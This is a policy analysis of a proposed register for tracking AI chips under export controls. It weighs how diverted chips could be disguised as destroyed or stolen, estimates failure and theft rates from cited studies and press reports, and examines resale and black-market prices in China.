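A destruction certificate is only as reliable as its link to a particular chip. An owner who wants to divert a working H100 could buy a dead one from a scrap dealer, give it the working chip's serial number, and present it for destruction. The inspector would see an H100 shredded and sign a certificate saying that the working chip had been destroyed.

Printed serial numbers offer little protection against this, as the alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case suggests. The number also identifies the board that carries the processor, and a skilled workshop can move the processor to another board. Workshops in China have done this with gaming cards to build versions better suited to AI.

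The CNAS draft tries to deal with this by defining the serial number as "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device". That works well for a register covering several generations of chips with different features. But the identifier that fits this definition can change when a chip fails, from the secret key to the printed number, which may be all an inspector has left. The register therefore has to link the two while the chip still works, and someone has to check that link from time to time.

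*OHGOOD* sets a higher standard for future chips. Jones would like software to be able to read the identifier, and ideally the chip would stop working if anyone removed it. Separate security chips that can hold a key cost less than a dollar. But Jones notes that the key would have to sit on the same silicon as the AI processor, because otherwise someone could swap the security chip. Jones would start the register with the weaker identifiers that exist today rather than wait.

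Some chips already have a key, including the H100, according to Scher and Thiergart. They say it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected the H100's key, and they think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use another device to sign in the chip's place. The owner could then divert the chip without reporting a loss, since the register would still receive valid signatures.

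Even a perfectly protected key can't identify a chip that no longer works. The plug-in scanner that Fist and Grunewald proposed for checking identities might get no response, in which case the inspector would have only a camera and the marks on the board to go by. The manufacturer may be able to read more from a failed chip than anyone else can, which is another reason to send dead chips to the manufacturer. The registrar can also keep the public key of every chip listed as destroyed. If such a chip ever signs a message again, the certificate of destruction was wrong. This would catch only careless diverters, because the operator of a secret data center has no reason to let its chips contact the register.

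Tracking dead chips until they are destroyed may be the best defense against swaps. The swap involving the scrap dealer requires a dead H100 that no one is tracking. If every broken chip stays on the register until someone certifies its destruction, its holder will eventually have to produce it. MIRI's rule would therefore protect destruction certificates as well as the register's totals, although dead chips already in circulation could still be used in swaps.

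Repair makes it harder to define "destroyed". A recycler might crush a processor but sell the cooling plate and the power components. Few people would object to that, but they might object if the recycler recovered the memory, since the United States also controls exports of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI's draft bans all salvage without permission, which avoids the question. A narrower definition could require permanent destruction of only the processor and the memory. In the H100, both are in a single package, so shredding the package destroys both.

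Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed enclosure, sealed around the chip and a small security processor, that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A clumsy repair or an attempt to steal the key might set it off. A register that covered such chips would need to record this new kind of loss separately from ordinary breakdowns and have someone examine the enclosure.

### Who should be able to see the register

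Jones argues that the register should be public by default. This would help researchers, build trust and make it harder to hide dangerous uses of chips. Similarly sensitive information is already public. The IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors, and public records of internet addresses show where military equipment connects to the network. Jones also lists more restrictive options: governments could see only the chips in their own countries, all members of a treaty could see everything, or approved researchers could apply for access.

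The main objection is that the register might help thieves. Jones acknowledges that someone could combine it with public data on ships, planes and trains to work out when chips were in transit, and says the threat needs further study. The proposed remedies are to delay publication, leave out vulnerable points in the supply chain, and release exact locations only in aggregate or to trusted partners.

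Loss records make the risk more serious. The example record above gives the address where a chip is being stored until collection, and a large data center might have hundreds of chips stored this way. Publication would also show diverters what the registrar considers normal. A company that could see how many chips its competitors wrote off each year would know how many it could falsely write off without standing out.

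There is a good case for publishing the identifiers of lost and stolen chips immediately, so that honest buyers can check a used chip before paying for it, much as phone networks check lists of stolen handsets. Identifiers of chips listed as destroyed should be published too, because nobody should be offering those chips for sale. The lists don't need to include addresses or owners' names. A sensible compromise might be to publish the identifiers and final status of missing and destroyed chips, publish national totals after a delay, and let only investigators see locations, shipments and evidence.

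### Whose law would apply

Jones would give the register to an international non-profit, and MIRI would give it to the treaty's technical body. The American proposals would give it to BIS, which could start sooner but has less reach. In the 2024 Convergence Analysis report, Deric Cheng found clear precedents for requiring American organizations to report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for enforcing such a requirement when both parties are foreign.

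To require a Malaysian company to report selling chips to an Indonesian one, the United States would have to rely on something like its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Cheng thought this would require drastically expanding the rule. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American supply chains, including future chips. Cheng expected substantial objections from allies worried about American surveillance and overreach.

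Grunewald and Fist were more optimistic in their 2025 paper. They expected small foreign distributors to report because failing to do so would bring heavy penalties, and because BIS could ask Nvidia and others to stop supplying them. Since Cheng wrote, the November 2026 rule has also strengthened their case by putting duties on later holders. But the threat of losing future supplies works best on companies that want more chips, and a front company that has just sent its entire stock to China may not mind closing.

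Loss reports are even harder to enforce abroad than transfer reports, because BIS has no buyer to question and can at best check with an insurer.

Allied governments could impose the duty themselves. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (2025) found that they often lack equivalents of the Foreign Direct Product Rule but can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips. A country doesn't need extraterritorial powers to require reports from data centers on its own soil. National registers that used the same categories of loss and exchanged identifiers could therefore cover much of what a single American register couldn't. They would still miss chips in countries that declined to take part, which is where a diverter would most want a chip to disappear.

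## How many AI chips fail, and how many are stolen or go missing?

A registrar told that 60 of an owner's 10,000 chips have failed this year needs to know whether that is normal. Judging that requires a baseline loss rate, which is the share of chips expected to leave service in a given period through ordinary failure, accident and theft. Nobody seems to have published one for AI chips. The few direct counts suggest that owners replace roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of their chips a year because of faults. Theft probably removes only a few chips in every 10,000.

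### Chips that owners had to replace

The best count of failed chips comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Technicians replaced four A100s because they would no longer start. They replaced two H100s because they had uncorrectable memory errors and the mechanism that swaps faulty rows of memory for spare ones had failed.

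The two groups together ran for about 1,340 chip-years and had six replacements, a rate of 0.45 percent a year. Because six is a small number, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 1 percent if chips fail independently. The H100s had a higher rate than the A100s (0.8 percent against 0.4), but with only two H100 replacements, the difference could easily be chance.

There is some reason to think the difference is real. Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory each and its A100s have 40, but both have the same maximum number of spare rows. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s. The H100s' other hardware was more reliable than the A100s'.

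Delta's chips may also be used less heavily than a company's. At one point in the study, its A100s averaged about 51 percent utilization and its newly installed H100s about 20 percent, whereas a company training a large model tries to keep its chips running around the clock. If heavy use wears chips out faster, commercial owners will replace more of them.

Old chips failed at a similar rate in a much smaller sample. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a model that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The operators replaced one GPU, or 0.8 percent, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards. A single failure is too few to estimate the true rate reliably, and the weakest chips may have failed under their first owners, before the count began.

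### Why most published failure rates are higher

In their 2023 registry plan, Fist and Grunewald guessed that about 5 percent of chips fail each year, which was reasonable at the time. Some newer figures are higher, but most of the newer figures count faults, and a fault usually doesn't put a chip permanently out of use.

The best-known figures on AI chip failures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7 percent of them caused by GPU problems. That is about 246 GPU problems in a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, or roughly 10 per 100 chips a year. Meta counted these because all the chips worked in step, and a fault in one could force the whole job to restart. The count doesn't show how many chips Meta removed.

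Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Meta attributed 214 of the newer job's 678 interruptions to the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or temperature control, which comes to about 3 GPU faults per 100 chips per year. Another 122 involved devices on the PCIe connection, which links GPUs and other parts to the rest of the server. Some of those were also GPU faults, and counting all 122 would raise the rate to about 5.

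Even within Meta, the rate depends on the job. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That is about 29 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year from all causes, nearly three times the rate on the smaller job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of the same size, or about 18 per 100 GPUs a year.

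Faults can far outnumber dead chips, because a few bad machines can produce many faults and a restart often clears a fault without anyone touching the hardware. On Delta, the A100s and H100s logged 16,642 serious errors, or almost 2,800 for every GPU that technicians replaced. When Meta's engineers investigated 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations, they traced all of them to seven servers. In the second-hand cluster, restarts and similar measures resolved 50 of the 58 incidents.

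With other figures, it isn't clear what is being counted. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, which can't plausibly be the share of GPUs that die. If it is the share of servers with any hardware fault, the rate for GPUs could be much lower, because a server has many other parts that can break.

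| Chips | What the operators counted | Number | Yearly rate per 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s on Delta, 895 days | GPUs replaced | 4 | 0.4 |
| 608 H100s on Delta, 146 days | GPUs replaced | 2 | 0.8 |
| 128 second-hand V100s, one year | GPUs replaced | 1 | 0.8 |
| About 32,000 GPUs at Meta | Interruptions attributed to GPUs | 214 to 336 | 3 to 5 |
| Up to 16,384 H100s training Llama 3, 54 days | Interruptions attributed to GPUs | About 246 | 10 |

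A registrar who confused the two kinds of rate could overlook hundreds of suspicious write-offs. An owner of 10,000 chips who wrote off 500 in a year could cite the 2023 guess or Meta's fault counts to make that number look normal. At Delta's replacement rate, the owner would have expected to replace about 45.

The rate also changes as engineers learn to run a new kind of chip. When Meta added AMD's MI350X to its data centers, the share of training jobs that failed rose, then fell by more than half from its peak as engineers fixed new problems, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). These are again failed jobs rather than dead chips, but replacements may follow a similar pattern. A register would therefore need a separate baseline for each model, with an allowance for more failures in the model's first months.

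### What happens to a chip after it is replaced

The 0.45 percent from Delta is a rate of removal, and some of the removed chips may be repaired. None of the studies above reports how many. If half were repaired, the share permanently lost would be about 0.2 percent.

The limited evidence suggests that many chips spend time with outside repairers. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI accelerators where server repair times depended mainly on the schedules of the outside firms that serviced the accelerators. If an owner of 10,000 chips sends away 45 a year and each is gone for three months, about 11 will be away at any time. If the owner reports far more than that as "in repair", it would be worth asking why.

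Replacing whole boards could matter more than the failure rate. With eight chips to a board, the same 45 failures could send up to 360 chips out of the building, 315 of them still working. If a register recorded all 360 as failed, its baseline would be 3.6 percent and it would no longer track the working chips. If it recorded only the 45, it would still list the other 315 at the wrong address.

### The cargo thefts of 2026

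Freight thieves in the United States are stealing fewer but more valuable loads. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, counted 3,594 incidents in 2025, down from 3,854 the year before, with losses of $725 million across all kinds of goods (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*). By the summer of 2026, incidents in the latest quarter were 26 percent below the previous year's level, but the value of the stolen goods had more than doubled, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026).

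The theft that drew most attention in November took place on 29 August, when a truck disguised as a food transporter collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California. The shipment was worth an estimated $11.4 million and was bound for Fort Worth, Texas. Investigators later lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The Bay Area News Group reported the case and the local station ABC7 relayed it, according to *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026). The Oakland police confirmed that they had received a report of grand theft on 13 September. They had announced no arrests at the time of the press reports.

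The police statement is good evidence that somebody reported a theft, but weaker evidence that AI chips were stolen, because nobody has said publicly which products were on the pallets, and Nvidia also makes gaming cards and networking equipment. Two weeks passed between the pickup and the police report, which is long enough to fly the hardware almost anywhere.

There is less evidence for the attacks on escorted trucks. In August, WIRED reported that drivers had rammed two private escort cars following trucks from Silicon Valley to Southern California. The trucks kept going and never arrived. The account came from Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, who withheld identifying details because of ongoing investigations. TechSpot notes that WIRED could not independently verify the incidents, although two other people in the industry had heard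 of such attacks. All three suspected that the truck drivers might have been involved. If so, these thefts would be hard to distinguish from diversions the owner had arranged.

The estimate of more than $100 million stolen since June comes from an NBC report in October. According to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026), NBC attributed the estimate to technology industry leaders and investigators, and itself identified about two dozen thefts since 2025. In one, thieves emptied a trailer carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia. In another, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after someone tampered with its GPS tracker. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which also draws on the NBC report, adds a $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada, and a $13 million theft around the Mojave Desert in June.

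Some of these may be the same thefts. The two $13 million loads could be one load, with one account giving its destination and the other giving where it disappeared. NBC's account also includes rammed escort cars and quotes Pachuca, so it may overlap with WIRED's. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Overhaul, a company that sells freight security, has recorded more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began tracking them. Many of the same thefts are probably in both this figure and the $100 million, so the two can't simply be added.

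The totals also cover many goods other than chips, which would not be on a chip register. In April thieves took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules bound for Texas. Goods that police recovered in May and June included cooling equipment, copper wire and eight pallets of switches made for Meta.

### How many chips the thieves may have taken

Converting the dollar losses into numbers of chips requires a price per chip. Megaspeed's imports, described earlier, cost about $34,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* quotes Olaf Groth, a professor at Berkeley's business school, using $550,000 as the price of a chip. That is far too high for one chip but plausible for a server with eight, or about $69,000 per chip. The table counts all the stolen goods as AI servers, so its figures are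 closer to upper limits than to best guesses.

| Theft | Reported value | GPUs at $34,000 each | GPUs at $69,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| California warehouse, December 2024 | More than $7 million | 210 | 100 |
| Reno, July 2025 (includes Apple products) | $15 million | 440 | 220 |
| Oakland, August 2026 | $11.4 million | 340 | 170 |
| Load bound for Georgia, 2026 | $13 million | 380 | 190 |
| Reno, 2026 | $38 million | 1,100 | 550 |
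| All reported data center equipment, June to October 2026 | More than $100 million | 2,900 | 1,500 |

At the lower price, thieves would be taking about 7,000 GPUs a year, or about 0.03 percent of the world's stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The share is smaller now because the stock has grown. But this estimate covers only American thefts, and some owners presumably don't report theirs. Even if the true number were three times as high, theft would remove fewer chips than ordinary breakdowns.

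The loss would still be serious for whoever suffered it. If the Oakland load held 340 AI chips, losing it was equivalent to more than seven years of failures at Delta's rate for an owner of 10,000 chips. That casts doubt on the idea that valuable chips rarely go missing in large numbers, at least during road transport.

### Whether stolen hardware reaches China

Some stolen hardware is plausibly smuggled abroad. David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, told Fortune that the thieves belong to larger crime rings that smuggle goods to places such as China, Russia and Iran. Higher prices abroad give them a motive. Groth says the chips sell for about double their American price abroad, and the Financial Times reported that the black-market price in China of one Nvidia workstation chip more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware goes further, stating in its headline that thieves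 "funnel hardware to China".

But no AI chip from a hijacked American truck seems to have been publicly traced to a Chinese buyer. Warrick's company also sells protection against these thefts, so it gains if customers take them seriously. Rogelberg points out that Epoch AI attributed none of its estimated smuggling to cargo theft. The smuggling cases described earlier mostly involve people who bought their chips. The goods that police have recovered were still in the United States, but this is weak evidence that stolen chips stay there, because American police are unlikely to recover anything that has already left.

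So far, far fewer AI chips appear to have reached China through theft than through purchases by front companies. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If all 7,000 GPUs stolen in a year went to China, and each had the capacity of an H100, they would amount to 2.5 percent of that. The share would be somewhat higher if the stolen GPUs were newer, more powerful chips.

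Some of the thieves may also be less expert than Warrick suggests. In September 2026 thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from the California warehouse of the self-driving truck company PlusAI. The trailers held 40,000 pounds of sand, which the company uses to simulate the weight of freight. Police found the trailers abandoned later that day.

### Thefts from data centers

The 2026 thefts happened while equipment was in transit or waiting to be moved. So did the $7 million warehouse theft in December 2024, a day before the chips were due at a Super Micro facility in San Jose. Companies that track cargo would not normally record thefts from working data centers, so their figures can't show how common such thefts are.

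In December 2017 and January 2018, burglars took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centers in Iceland. There seems to be no public case of AI chip theft on that scale. Data centers usually have guards, cameras and access logs, and a server with eight GPUs is too heavy to carry out unnoticed. An employee who stole spare GPUs one at a time would be harder to spot, and the owner might treat the losses as stock-keeping errors.

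### Fires, floods and war

A single disaster could destroy more chips than years of ordinary faults. At Delta's rate, a fire that destroyed 10,000 chips would equal a year's failures among more than two million chips. No public report seems to describe a loss on that scale, but several disasters at ordinary data centers show that one is possible.

In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg run by the French company OVHcloud and damaged another. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon destroyed 96 computer systems. Floods may be less dangerous to chips than fires. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, water reached generators and fuel pumps in data center basements, but the servers were on higher floors.

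War has become a more realistic cause of chip losses. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. There seems to be no public count of AI chips lost there. As the Gulf states build large AI data centers, a single strike could prevent inspectors from reaching thousands of chips, at least for a time.

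### A provisional baseline

For an owner of 10,000 chips, the evidence supports something like the following.

| Cause | Chips expected per year | How they would leave | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that requires replacement | About 45, plausibly 15 to 100 | Singly, or eight at a time on a shared board | Six replacements at one site |
| Theft in transit | About 3 on average | Hundreds at once, and none in most years | Press and industry reports of US thefts |
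| Fire, flood or war | Unknown, and none in most years | Possibly thousands at once | Disasters at ordinary data centers |
| Theft from a data center | Unknown | Probably few at a time | No published counts |
| Chips that nobody can find | Unknown | Unknown | No published counts |

Averages are misleading for every kind of loss except failures. Most owners lose no chips to hijackers, while a few lose a whole truckload. The registrar can reasonably compare an owner's failures with an average rate, but would have to examine each theft or fire individually.

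Failures can also come in groups. Salpekar and colleagues found that a software fault in storage drives had caused a growing number of them to fail. A similar defect in a batch of AI chips could disable hundreds within weeks. Other owners of the same model should then be reporting the same problem, and the manufacturer should know about it.

Worldwide, the uncertainty about how many chips fail is larger than the smuggling a register would be meant to catch. About 100,000 of 22 million H100-equivalents would need replacing each year at a failure rate of 0.45 percent, and 1.1 million at 5 percent. The difference of about 1 million is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025.

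Companies almost certainly have better figures. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* mentions that Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware in its Nvidia and AMD fleets, and manufacturers see the chips returned under warranty. A regulator could ask a few large operators for replacement counts by model and age, and for what happened to each chip afterwards. It would be best to ask before loss reports have consequences, because owners who know their figures will set the baseline have a reason to inflate them.

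The number of chips that go missing would remain the hardest to estimate. The general export rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so some owners may not know how many chips they have lost.

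## Does resale value keep AI chips in secure hands?

Jones argues that large loss reports should be rare. This assumes that chips worth tracking are valuable, that owners guard them because they bear the cost of losing them, and that owners who upgrade sell their old chips instead of destroying them. It also assumes, though Jones doesn't say so, that lawful buyers pay the best price. Otherwise a chip's value would also be a reason to divert it.

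Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the claims that old chips stay valuable and that owners seldom scrap them in bulk. But unlawful buyers pay the most for Nvidia's newest chips. In autumn 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking several times the American price.

### What old chips are worth

Quoted prices for an A100, a model from 2020, range from about $2,000 to $9,500. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, puts used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 for new ones in 2023. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) found refurbished A100s at about $7,800 from specialist dealers and quotes a Reddit user who put the eBay price at $2,000 to $4,000. *The market behind AI hardware*, the front page of the trading venue Stoa, lists A100s at $9,490 and H100s at $25,860 but does not state whether they are new or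 used.

The prices differ partly because Laurent's refurbished A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory, while Stoa's have 80. Laurent warns that published figures are mostly asking prices, so nobody outside the trade knows what buyers pay.

Resale prices don't always fall as chips age. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, then dropped sharply in price. But Barkr, a reseller whose index tracks second-hand prices for the same models over time, found that prices were 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024, a record for the index. The index covers many models, which may be why it doesn't show the H100's fall.

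Rents support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents recovered, although most observers before late 2025 had expected them to fall steeply as newer chips arrived. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In October an H100 still rented for about $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented out all year at that rate would bring in $24,000, almost as much as Stoa's price for the chip.

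Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* gives a reason to doubt that chips will keep their resale value. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a data center with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing old chips. If an H100's electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns, its resale value would approach zero. That point seemed far off in October 2026. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling doubled that, the electricity would cost about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a twentieth of its hourly rent. Still, today's prices depend on a shortage, and a registrar shouldn't assume the shortage is permanent.

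### Who pays when a chip goes missing

Losing 1,000 H100s costs an owner about $26 million in hardware at Stoa's price, plus up to $24 million a year in rental income. That gives owners a strong reason to secure their chips. But lenders and insurers can bear part of the loss, and the people who handle the chips usually don't own them.

Lenders now accept AI chips as collateral for billions of dollars in loans. In March 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan secured by its hardware and a customer contract. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating.

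These loans restrict what owners can do with the chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined borrowing by three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale. Loan agreements often let a borrower sell equipment in the ordinary course of business, but these companies' agreements exclude GPU servers from every exception that permits such sales. A borrower that quietly sold a rack would therefore breach its loan as well as any register's rules.

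Lenders' interest in the chips may do less to keep them secure than it seems to. Cape Fear Advisors argues that the lenders' real collateral is the revenue, because the amount a company can borrow depends on its customer contracts and on how comfortably its income covers the debt. A lender that watches income might not notice 50 spare chips missing from a storeroom, though it would notice if 5,000 rented chips stopped earning.

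Lenders' interest in the hardware itself may be growing. A later CoreWeave loan, for $2.6 billion, runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or lease the capacity to someone else. Repayment in the last two years therefore depends on CoreWeave still having the old chips and customers for them.

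Insurance shifts some of the cost of lost chips from owners to insurers. Insurers' terms for AI chips are mostly private, but a standard American property policy covers fire and many thefts. It typically doesn't pay for missing goods when the only evidence is a shortage at stocktaking. The owner therefore bears the whole cost of an unexplained shortage, which encourages careful stock-keeping but also gives the owner a reason to report the shortage as a burglary. For thefts that the policy covers, the owner has less reason to spend money on prevention, although insurers can counter this with deductibles and security requirements.

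The argument also depends on a company and its staff having the same incentives. High resale value gives the company a reason to guard its chips, but a technician who loses track of an H100 doesn't pay for it, and one who steals it gains something worth $26,000. The Super Micro prosecution illustrates the difference, since the defendants include a co-founder but not the company.

### What owners do with old chips

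Company accounts are a poor guide to when chips will leave service. Accountants spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders accepted a six-year life with no value left at the end. In early 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five.

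Investors and executives disagree about whether these periods are too long. Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

For a register, the gap between a chip's book value and its market value may matter more than who is right. An A100 bought in 2020 and depreciated over six years had a book value of zero by the end of 2026, but would still sell for thousands of dollars. If it went missing, the accounts would show no loss. An owner whose security staff rely on those accounts could stop watching chips that thieves still want.

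Many owners keep their old chips for years before selling or destroying them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud ran Nvidia's P100 until nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft's ran the V100 for eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. If H100s stay in use as long, some will still be in service in 2030 or 2031. One explanation, from Cape Fear Advisors, is that buildings with enough power and cooling are scarcer than chips, so an owner gains more by finding a new customer for a working rack than by taking it apart.

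When owners do retire whole clusters, at least some sell them. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a lot of 300 racks with 9,600 A100s, which works out to $6,250 per A100, including everything else in the racks. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, and said it had received requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026)). Standard Mobile Company says the largest technology companies are already retiring clusters barely two years old. That is hard to reconcile with Zeoli's eight and nine years, and a reseller has an interest in saying that supply is plentiful.

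Reselling chips well also takes planning, which owners may neglect. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li, of the disposal firm Re-Teck, thinks operators should plan the second life of AI hardware before they first install it. Li's firm sells such services, but her advice suggests that some operators don't plan this early.

It is harder to say how many chips large cloud companies destroy. Microsoft reports that it reuses or recycles about 90 percent of its retired servers and components. But recycling can mean shredding a chip for its metals, so Microsoft could still be destroying many chips, and the figure does not clearly support Jones.

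### Owners with good reason to destroy chips

Jones's exception for intelligence agencies and other very security-conscious owners probably covers more companies than it seems to. Contractors and cloud companies that handle classified work can face the same disposal rules as the agencies they serve. A commercial company could therefore have a good reason to shred 2,000 working chips, and a dishonest company could falsely claim to have one. The registrar could ask which rule required the destruction and check with the agency that imposed it.

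Chips with no ordinary second-hand market are another exception, and possibly a larger one. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and run most of them in their own data centers. A used H100 works in any suitable server, but one of Amazon's chips would be of little use to a buyer without Amazon's surrounding equipment and software. When these companies replace such chips, they may well destroy thousands of them. Smugglers would also find the chips hard to sell, so reports of their destruction would cover many chips but would probably be less worrying.

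Rule changes can also suddenly shrink the lawful market. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that after the rule of 19 November 2026, sellers began offering thousands of Nvidia's B300s, among its most advanced chips. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. This partly supports Jones, because owners tried to sell chips they could no longer use as planned. But the rule also left the owners of thousands of chips needing new buyers while forbidden buyers in China were paying more than ever.

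### Forbidden buyers pay more

The price of a B300 server, which holds eight of the chips, rose roughly sixfold in China within a year.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | About $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan | $1 million | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | More than 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2 |
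| September 2026 | More than 15 million yuan | About $2.2 million | 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | More than 17 million yuan | About $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | Not given in yuan | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from Reuters reporting in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The third comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The September and October figures come from *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300") in the Chinese magazine Caijing, and the last comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The multiples mostly use Reuters' American price of about $550,000. They would be larger with Thubron's price of $400,000.

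The sources for the April report attributed the jump in prices partly to enforcement, because black-market supply ran short after US authorities prosecuted Wally Liaw. A successful crackdown on one supply route therefore raises the reward for finding another, such as falsely reporting chips as lost.

An owner who diverted a server would not receive the full quoted price. Caijing describes a broker who spent two months in Shenzhen looking for B300s and completed no deals. The broker once joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and all of them turned out to be middlemen. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery. Supposed buyers sent fake bank records. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, which should lower what a careful buyer will pay. But with quotes at four or five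 times the American price, an owner could accept half the quoted price and still make far more than from a lawful sale.

The premium seems much smaller for older chips. According to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026), the price of A100 servers in China rose from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 in the first half of 2026. If these servers hold eight chips each, the higher price is about $11,000 per chip. That would be only slightly more than Stoa's price, but still a large markup over the resellers' prices of $2,800 to $4,500.

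### Thieves, hand-overs and age

High prices also attract thieves. Theft in transit seems to take only a few chips in every 10,000 each year, and burglaries of AI data centers seem to be rare, so security probably prevents most thefts where chips spend most of their time. The thefts are concentrated where chips change hands or wait to be moved. High resale value is a reason to expect fewer losses from locked buildings, but not from trucks.

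The argument that resale value keeps chips in secure hands depends on owners selling them, and each sale adds a journey and a new owner. If a registrar loses track of 1 percent of chips at each sale, about 3 percent will be lost after three sales. The share lost may also rise with each sale, because used chips tend to pass from large, well-known companies to smaller ones that a registrar knows less about. Megaspeed shows that a newcomer's size is a poor guide to its reliability. Epoch AI attributes more than a third of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions to the company, which was founded in 2023.

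Resale can help a register keep track of chips when the buyer and seller are both honest. If both have to confirm each sale, the register gets a fresh record at every hand-over, whereas chips that stay in one building for eight years may go unchecked. A lawful buyer who has paid $26,000 for an H100 also has a reason to make sure that it arrives. Neither safeguard helps when the buyer is a front company that will report the chip stolen six months later.

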